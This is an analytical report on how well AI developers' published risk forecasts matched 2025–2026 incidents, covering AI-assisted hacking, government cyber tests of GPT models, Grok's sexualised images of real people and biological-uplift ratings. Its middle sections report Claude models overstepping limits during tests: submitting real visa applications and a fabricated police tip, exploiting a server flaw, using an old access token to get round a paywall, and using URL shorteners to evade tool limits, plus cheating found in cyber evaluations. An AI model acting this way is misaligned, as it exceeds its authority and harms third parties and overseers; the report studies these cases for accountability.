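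Two parts of the May assessment left that context out. The hacking tests measured what Claude could do without human help, but the attackers supplied judgement where Claude was weak. A model that solves only half of the network exercises alone can be very useful to a team that checks its work. The misuse tests used 250 coding requests, most of them clearly prohibited. Anthropic had noticed that in longer conversations Claude sometimes answered requests presented as research or education with replies that "were not clearly harmless". It didn't publish how often this happened, so readers had no estimate of how well the safeguards would resist a plausible cover story.

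Anthropic's claim to have predicted the development also depends on the date of the prediction. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) declared an "inflection point" and warned that progress "could become quite fast". This was a fair warning to the public, but it appeared on October 3, more than two weeks after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. The May card is a better test because it came before both cases, but in it Anthropic predicted only the direction of change.

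The same October post shows how quickly a correct description of a model can become outdated. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 really was small. Less than two months later, Sonnet 4.5 solved a larger share of Cybench in one try than Opus 4.1 did in ten. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 specifically to find and fix security flaws, so the jump was partly the company's choice, and it could have anticipated it. The test could no longer measure progress by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that Anthropic restricted to trusted defenders. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card, gives first-try scores of 100% for both Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6.

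### GPT-5.6 Sol and the model released eight weeks later

In July 2026, OpenAI made a more specific claim in the GPT-5.6 system card. It wrote that Sol and the smaller model Terra could find vulnerabilities, but "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in its tests. It rated their cyber capability "High", one level below "Critical". OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

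The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later tested Sol independently. Its test network, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive research. Security experts had reviewed the design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, as AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. The results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026), were:

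| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a technical fault stopped a twelfth) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists the conditions that helped: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start.

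The easy conditions make Sol's failures more convincing, because a model that can't break in with its safeguards off and nobody watching is unlikely to do better against a guarded company. But the same conditions make the Astra models' successes a less convincing forecast of real attacks. All 12 runs also used the same network. The results suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on that network at least 74% of the time (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), but they can't show how it would do on a different one.

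So OpenAI's statement about Sol holds up, at least on this network. OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face that same month, but this contradicts the statement only if those systems count as hardened and Sol acted alone. But the statement was a poor guide to the next model. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, and rated the new model Critical, as Mathrubhumi reports. A company that planned a year of security work around the July card would have been badly prepared by autumn.

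OpenAI had given some warning. It wrote in the July card that defenders' current advantage "may narrow", and before Astra's release it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. The card itself gave no dates, and a system card doesn't have to describe a model that doesn't exist yet. But OpenAI could estimate better than anyone how capable its next model would be. It could have published a probability that any model it released within six months would reach Critical, and readers could have scored that by January. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a similar estimate from its signatories, though they don't necessarily have to publish it.

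AISI was also surprised when the Astra models solved its test network on the first attempt. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time.

### Why "cannot complete an attack" can stop being true so suddenly

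Other tests show a large improvement between the two generations, but not from complete failure to complete success. The security company Irregular gave Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same tasks, some on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard tasks rose from 17% to 39%, and average success on its attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Neither model solved any task in the top difficulty class.

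A network attack is a chain of steps, and a failure at any of them can end it. If a model has the same chance *q* of completing each of *n* steps, its chance of completing the whole attack is

P(complete attack) = qⁿ

For an invented attack with 30 steps, small gains per step make an enormous difference:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
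| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

A developer that tested the 80% model a dozen times would almost certainly see no successes, and would probably see none with the 90% model either. Its system card would then describe both models in the same way, even though the 80% model is much further from being dangerous. Real attacks are less rigid, since a model can retry a step or find another route, but a developer could still give much earlier warning by reporting how far along the chain each model got.

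Results also depend on how much the tester spends. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of programs with a limit of $2 per flaw. With 30 tries and no such limit, it succeeded on 66.7%, at about $45 per task. A statement that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete without the budget, because a serious attacker can spend more than $2 per flaw.

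### Forecasts with numbers in them

AISI has published estimates of speed that people can compare with later results. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of cyber task it can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long the task would take a human expert. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start of a year, by the end they would be able to do 2.8-hour tasks under the first estimate and 5.9-hour tasks under the second. Newer models then exceeded both projections.

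This is the clearest trajectory error in the public record on cyber capability. AISI got the direction right but the speed wrong. Both estimates were too low, but two estimates based on overlapping data can't establish a bias. The February figure also described growth since late 2024, so part of the revision may have come from measuring the same past months differently.

The measurements also have problems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) limited how much text a model could process per task, and later found that raising such limits changes how fast progress appears to be. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. If a model finds a shortcut to the answer, its time horizon will look longer than its hacking ability justifies.

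A forecast of capability is not enough to predict the number of successful attacks, which also depends on how many people try, how often the developer's safeguards stop them and how well the targets defend themselves. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its earlier test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Defences may also improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results.

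Anthropic could test its prediction that attacks like the August extortion would become more common. It would need to publish monthly figures for how many such operations it detected, how many got past its safeguards and how heavily people used Claude Code. It would also need to keep its detection methods fixed for part of the comparison, because it built new detectors after both cases.

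## Claude's unplanned actions on live websites during tests

The hackers who used Claude in 2025 did so after Anthropic had released it. A model can also do damage while a company is still testing it. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken actions nobody intended on real websites, mostly during tests and sometimes while its own staff were using the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups:

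- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting at data that normally required an access token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to get round limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The two with the most published detail both involve forms.

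### The visa applications and the police tip

In the first episode, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the copy sometimes failed to load, or the model closed it. The model then went to the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

In the second, looser test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. Its message, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), mentioned "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although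 the page contained no description.

| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Date | One in May 2026, 19 in August | July 18, 2026 |
| Model | A research model, not one of Anthropic's most capable | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Result | The State Department processed none of them | Marked as spam; never reached investigators |
| Anthropic found it | Late September | September 28 |
| Agency heard about it | October 8 | October 7 or 8 (accounts differ) |

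Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine or ten to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The police department found no sign of a breach, but said this didn't make it less serious for an AI to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. The State Department reported no damage to its systems.

The White House reacted more strongly. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force. The task force called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. It described disclosure as "not optional", but the statement didn't specify a penalty.

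Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked all the disclosed cases in testing. That is encouraging, but blocking cases the company already knew about is weaker evidence that the tool works than blocking new ones would be.

### What Anthropic had already written about overreach

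Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases. According to 박정환's (2026) detailed Korean summary of the October disclosure, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들*, the visa model was an undisclosed research model. If Anthropic never released it, it had no release decision to document in a system card.

Anthropic had described similar behaviour in other Claude models. In February 2026, about three months before the first visa application, it released a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model had sent emails without authorisation and taken risky actions in coding tasks without asking.

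*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). Mythos Preview was one of the models in Anthropic's October disclosure, which said it had got round restrictions on a university's server. The model couldn't reach a public tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it copied the code of a script on the server, found a flaw in the script and ran its own commands on the server.

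So Anthropic knew that its models sometimes exceeded their authority, but its risk reports were designed to assess much worse outcomes. In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic argued that they posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover milder misalignment such as sycophancy. Even if its conclusion was correct, it would not have helped anyone predict a false police tip.

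The two form episodes also involve different failures. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This fits the visa applications, where the practice form was missing and the model found the real one, but not the tip, where nothing was in the model's way. Anthropic thinks Haiku 4.5 was only producing example content when it submitted the tip. It was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

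A false murder tip is arguably destructive, which would mean the model broke its instructions. Either way, training the model to stop when it gets stuck would probably have prevented the visa applications but not the tip. To prevent the tip, Anthropic needed a list of permitted actions instead of forbidden ones, or a model better at judging which forms matter.

### Were the tests supposed to be separate from the real world?

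Anthropic had made that assumption in an earlier set of incidents. Between April and July 2026, Claude got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in environments that should have been offline but were misconfigured. This was plainly a context error, since the testers believed the environments were isolated.

In most of the October cases, the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose. As 박정환 explains, it is hard to imitate the web realistically when testing how well a model finds obscure information. AI companies also run many of the same public tests, and their scores are comparable only if they all run them the same way. The mistake was therefore to give a model live access without limiting what it could change. In the visa test, the model stayed off the State Department's website only because the practice form usually worked.

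This difference affects which fix is needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that intervenes when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. This is a sensible response to the cybersecurity incidents, but those triggers don't cover a model that submits a form during a test with authorised internet access.

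In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested whether the models behaved this way only because they thought nothing was real. It rewrote parts of a transcript to make the situation look more obviously real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. The test used one modified transcript from a hacking exercise, so it shows little about visa forms, but it is a reason not to assume that models will behave better once they know a website is real.

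In the same assessment, Anthropic predicted that the misbehaviour in those incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are partial evidence against this prediction, because Claude ran commands on a university's server, which is a form of hacking, during a science task. However, these cases were much milder, and most of them still happened in tests.

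Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) describes an incident that happened during real work rather than a test. An Anthropic employee wanted public vote counts for an internal statistics project, which is close to how a customer would use the model. The state of Georgia charges a fee for this data. Without being asked to, Claude requested an access token from an old version of the state's website and used it to get the counts for free. It didn't access individual voters' records.

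Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. But it doesn't think the problem is limited to badly written tests, because people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

### Why 21 forms don't give a rate

As with the deleted files, calculating a rate from the count requires the number of uses, in this case test runs. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times because a model does it slightly differently each time.

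The jump from one application in May to 19 in August also doesn't show that the model was getting worse. Anthropic may have run the test more often in August, or the practice page may have been broken for a day and caused all 19, which would make them closer to one event than to 19 separate ones.

The figure for Mythos Preview is a rate per completion, and a long task takes many completions. If the rate is exactly 0.01% and completions are independent, a developer that runs a 200-completion task 1,000 times should expect about 20 runs with a workaround. The October cases are therefore compatible with what Anthropic had published, though they could still have surprised a reader of the card.

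More cases will probably come to light as Anthropic widens its search, so a rising count would not by itself show that the behaviour is becoming more common. The search began in July with cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then moved on to tests with internet access. Anthropic is now searching lower-risk tests, employees' use of Claude and the environments in which it trains its models.

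All this should be easier to settle for these tests than for the public use of a chatbot, because the developer chose the tasks, knows how many times it ran them and has the transcripts. It could publish the number of runs and unauthorised actions for each test without naming the organisations affected.

### Scoring a harmless outcome

Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal seems right for what happened. But it is a poor guide to how bad the next such event might be, because the police website's spam marking and the State Department's handling of incomplete forms kept the harm low, and Anthropic controlled neither.

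One way to score such a case is to record two figures, the harm that occurred and the average harm to expect from events of the same kind:

expected severity = Σ P(outcome | event) × harm from that outcome

Suppose, as an invented example, that of every 100 false tips like this one, spam filters stop 90, nine waste 5 hours of detectives' time each, and one sends detectives after the wrong person and wastes 200 hours. The expected severity is (9 × 5 + 200) ÷ 100 = 2.45 hours per tip. The actual tip wasted none of their time, and this forecast gave that result a probability of 90%. A rival forecast that such tips never do any harm would give it 100%, so the evidence favours the rival by a factor of only 1.1.

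Twenty harmless visa applications are better evidence than one harmless tip, but not by as much as it seems. If each application independently had a 14% chance of getting through, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 failed. These were also all incomplete forms sent to the same office, so they probably failed for the same reason.

The severity estimate should also include time to detection. If the tip had got past the filter, detectives could have worked on it for more than two months before Anthropic discovered it was false.

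It is easy to exaggerate with this method because a critic can always imagine a worse outcome. An anonymous message that doesn't describe a suspect is not very likely to send detectives after an innocent person, so a reviewer shouldn't give that outcome a high probability. Reviewers should base the probabilities on records where possible. For example, Philadelphia's police could check how many anonymous tips get past the filter and how much time they spend on the false ones.

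### Should testing and internal use count as deployment?

A system card is meant to support a decision about release, but none of these actions depended on that decision. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, the model in the visa case was for research, and the Georgia data was for an employee's project. These differences don't matter to the people who receive the forms.

Some public incident records include incidents that happened before a model's release. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists the cybersecurity breaches on the grounds that the models' malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. OpenAI models under test also compromised systems at Hugging Face in July 2026.

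It seems better to require a risk forecast when a test gives a model access to real websites than to treat every test as a deployment. Before connecting the model, the developer would write a short forecast for that test, covering which systems the model could change, how many runs there will be, what the worst plausible action is and how soon someone would notice. Treating every test as a deployment would be circular, because a developer would have to finish its risk assessment before running the tests on which the assessment depends. It would also discourage people from testing models in demanding conditions, which is how they find out about unplanned actions.

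Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the companies' tests.

There are at least two replies. First, the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so it is hard to see how it could cover a July 2026 test of Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale. Second, the same article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act defines that phrase as testing an AI system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it complies with the law, and a company could answer that a public benchmark does neither.

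Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Georgia case may well fall within that exception, but it would be harder to say the same of a false accusation in a murder case.

The European Commission may soon have to take a position on the exemption. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The reported concern is agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, not the forms. If the Commission concludes that the exemption doesn't cover such tests, developers will have a legal reason to assess a test's risks before running it.

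## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Before Claude submitted real forms, Anthropic had at least warned that its models sometimes overstepped their instructions. Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched an image-editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and no public risk assessment of it can be found. xAI's model Grok has an account on X, the social network Musk also owns, and replies publicly to users' posts. The feature let people alter real photos with a request as short as "put her in a bikini", an example from a news agency report on LexisNexis. Within days, Grok was posting huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women, and some of children.

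### What xAI had published

In the August 2025 version of its risk framework, xAI (2025) covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It concentrated on disasters that would cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Its two numerical limits for release required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. The framework did not mention sexual images, photos of real people or children.

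xAI (2025) updated the framework on December 30, the day after the feature appeared, and still didn't mention these subjects. The new version did include a promise to adapt the framework "before major new capabilities are launched".

The company's model cards, its name for system cards, covered slightly more. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with no card. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, xAI listed child sexual abuse material among the content that Grok should refuse to produce and that separate filters should block. The company reported that Grok answered a 0.00 share of the harmful requests in a test set of several thousand, and it rated the model a low risk for malicious use.

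Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the earlier test had mistakenly covered only English. Across six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5–7% of the harmful requests. xAI again listed a filter for child abuse material, but published miss rates only for its biology and chemistry filters. Neither card reported a test of image generation or editing, or mentioned intimate images of adults.

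### How many images Grok posted

The two main estimates come from The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the CCDH's method.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days from December 29 |
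| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Method | Deliberately conservative review of posts | Random sample of 20,000 images |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million, of women | 3.0 million, of women, men and children |

The estimates are closer than they appear from the totals. CCDH estimated almost two million images of women, and much of the remaining difference comes from counting images of men as well.

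Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. That count gives the total a 95% range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it depends on only about 100 images in the sample.

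Labelling errors could matter more. CCDH used AI-assisted classification, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). If the classifier wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 other images as likely showing children, it would add 20 images to the sample and about 4,600 to the estimate. Missed images of children would lower the estimate. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is too firm, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and CCDH counted images that *likely* showed children.

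The three million figure also counts images rather than victims, and one person could appear in many of them. CCDH didn't assess whether people had consented, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some clearly had, such as Musk, who reposted a picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. But CCDH counted only images that Grok posted publicly on X, so it missed any that people made in private.

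### How a small share becomes a large number

A developer can estimate the scale of this kind of harm before launch:

harmful images per day = requests per day × share that are harmful × share of those that safeguards miss

xAI had a figure for the first factor by August 2025. Its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, made more than 34 million images in two days, according to a statement by Musk in eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett*. That is 17 million a day.

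If one request in 10,000 were for a sexualised image of a child, and safeguards missed 3% of these, the rate at which xAI's filter missed restricted biology questions, Grok would make 51 such images a day. The biology filter missed 20% when the request included text designed to override the model's instructions. At that rate, Grok would make 340 a day.

A developer that tested a random sample of 10,000 ordinary requests would have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. It would have to oversample the risky requests to find the problem, as with the rarest failures in ChatGPT.

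The adult images were a different problem, because sexualised images made up most of what Grok posted. If 65% of images are sexualised, a random sample of 20 has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of including none. So anyone at xAI who looked at a few of the account's pictures in early January would have seen what was happening. A small trial before launch might not have revealed it, since many people probably got the idea from seeing other users' requests.

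### The restrictions and xAI's position

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14. After the second change, Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, no matter who asked, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X also said that Grok would stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis in places where such pictures are illegal.

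These limits worked better on X than elsewhere. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the limits and found that its public account no longer produced as many sexualised images. But the separate chatbot still made them, even when the reporters warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still on Grok's website.

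xAI has published no detailed account of what went wrong. The closest thing is a post from Grok's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Grok attributes surge in sexual images to lapse in safeguards*, which blamed "lapses in safeguards" for the images of children. This is poor evidence about the cause, because a chatbot can write a plausible explanation without anyone having investigated. When Reuters asked about the images, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies."

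xAI says it forbids this use of Grok and has added safeguards against it. Its acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualising children. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), published in May, also prohibits sharing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and explains how to get them removed. The company has also blamed users. OECD's *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026) describes its lawsuit against a South Carolina man it accuses of misusing Grok to make such images.

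### Left out, misjudged or accepted?

xAI can hardly have been unaware of the hazard. An app for undressing women in photos had appeared by about 2019. Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose by 400% in the first half of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation figures in Fox News' *Grok AI scandal sparks global alarm over child safety*.

There were also warnings about Grok itself. In August 2025, a journalist who tried Grok Imagine's "Spicy" setting got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, published a response titled *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. People had been using Grok's account on X to make explicit deepfakes since that summer, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

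xAI had even promised to look for this hazard. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, as AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* points out. If xAI left the hazard out of its assessment, the omission would resemble OpenAI's failure to test GPT-4o for flattery.

A second possibility is that xAI expected some abuse but misjudged the effect of one-step editing on a public network. Anyone could now reply to a woman's photo with a one-line request, and she and her followers could see the result. Each reply also showed other people how to do it. In its framework, xAI had treated Grok's public use on X mainly as an advantage, because the company could watch for problems and respond rapidly. Public posting did let outsiders count the images, but the first restriction took 11 days,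 and by CCDH's estimate Grok posted about 270,000 sexualised images a day in the meantime. This would be an error of context, and the repair would be to test each new feature where people will use it.

The third explanation is that xAI accepted the risk. The company and Musk had promoted Grok as less restrained than its competitors, and their first response to the scandal was to charge for the feature. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media argued that this was not an oversight: "That's a business model." The paywall is weaker evidence than Torney suggests, because it could also have been a quick way to reduce the number of images, and X added further restrictions five days later. A company's tolerance of a harm after launch also doesn't establish that it expected the harm beforehand.

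xAI plausibly accepted images of adults in bikinis, since it had marketed a permissive product and its cards contained no rule against such pictures. It had a ban and a filter for sexualised images of children, so it seems more likely that those safeguards failed in a setting where the company hadn't tested them well enough. Only dated internal documents could confirm either explanation.

### Recording "no forecast found"

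The table separates what xAI had published about each component from what happened.

| Component | Published before launch | What happened | Can outsiders judge the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | Child abuse material named; no forecast found for adults' intimate images | Grok posted sexualised images of both | Only for children |
| Context | Public use on X would help xAI spot and respond to risks | Public posting also spread the images | Partly |
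| Probability | Refusal rates for other tests; no forecast found for image editing | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days | No |
| Severity | No forecast found | Harm to the people shown, with no overall measure | No |
| Trajectory | No forecast found | A surge within days of launch | No |

A result of "no forecast found" does not show that xAI misjudged the hazard. To show that, a reviewer would need an assessment of the feature that omitted or dismissed the hazard. xAI may have made no assessment, or it may have made one and kept it private, as the EU Code often allows. If it made none, it needs to start making them. If it made a good one and ignored it, the problem was in the decision to launch.

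Silence is also different from a forecast of zero, so reviewers should leave it unscored, as seismologists do when a model doesn't forecast magnitudes.

The way reviewers record missing forecasts can change their conclusions. Suppose they study ten incidents and find forecasts for six, three of which missed the hazard. The error rate among those six is 50%. If the reviewers count the four missing forecasts as missed hazards, the rate rises to 70%, and developers seem worse at imagining hazards than the evidence supports. If they count the four as correct, it falls to 30%, and developers can improve their record by not publishing forecasts. It's better to report three errors in six forecasts and four cases with no forecast, and to list the documents searched so that others can correct the result if they find another one.

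xAI's later documents would only partly fill the gap. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on child safety. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) says it may evaluate a model again after a serious incident, or if a new integration into its systems materially increases risk, which could cover a feature like photo editing on X. But none of the framework's four main risk domains is about intimate images.

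### What regulators have found so far

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, may be able to establish whether an assessment existed. It opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026, partly to determine whether X had carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, as UK law has required since March 2025. Ofcom is also asking whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). X would have made this assessment as a platform. Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

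In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. The latest update in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), from October 14, reports neither a fine nor a finding that X broke the law. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's investigation was also still pending on December 3, according to Vergnolle. Vergnolle sees it as a test of the EU's rules on how large platforms assess their risks. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that California and the UK's data protection regulator have also opened inquiries. Several countries banned Grok during the scandal.

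Private lawsuits could also make internal documents public. OECD's *Lawsuit Against xAI Over Grok AI's Role in Generating Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a suit by a woman and three teenagers who allege that people used Grok to turn childhood photos into explicit images. OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) describes a suit by an abuse survivor who alleges that Grok used real images of her abuse to generate new ones. The plaintiffs in both suits accuse xAI of failing to put safeguards in place, so the courts may have to examine what the company knew about the risk before launch.

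## Biological-misuse ratings and harm that has not been seen

xAI published no forecast of a harm that followed within days. With biological weapons the problem is reversed. Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that their models might help a novice make one, and nobody has publicly tied such an attack to either company's models. Checking these warnings helps to avoid the bias of studying only harmful cases, but there is no event to compare them with.

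### What the companies claimed in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which read requests and replies in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. ASL-3 is meant for models that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining or using weapons of mass destruction. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", but did not claim that Opus 4 could give such help. It added that it might switch the safeguards off if they proved unnecessary.

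OpenAI made a similar claim in July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code. It treated the agent as "High" in biology, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. But the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was taking a "precautionary approach". Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

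Both statements describe the company's evidence as too weak to show that the model was safe without extra protection. They don't predict an attack, or even assert that the model could help with one, so the absence of attacks can't contradict them. But outsiders can check whether the evidence really left the question open.

For Opus 4, the evidence included a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an "uplift" of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 times, so Opus 4 narrowly passed. If the internet group had scored 22%, the uplift would have been 2.9. With groups that small, it was reasonable to say that the trial couldn't settle whether the risk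 was acceptable. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

However, Anthropic relied on judgement across many tests rather than a fixed rule. On two tests of virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the need for ASL-3 and a score above 80% indicated it. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored between these thresholds, at 55% and 64%, and Anthropic released it without the ASL-3 safeguards. That decision is defensible because the model's uplift in the planning trial was only 1.70.

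OpenAI's evidence depended more on expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with such a trial. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked seven experts to use a version without safeguards for three to five hours. They thought it could help graduate students considerably, but that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months.

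### Firmer wording in 2026

OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording for GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since extended its High rating to cheaper and faster models. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of its Instant models to get the rating, and in July 2026 OpenAI gave it to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest.

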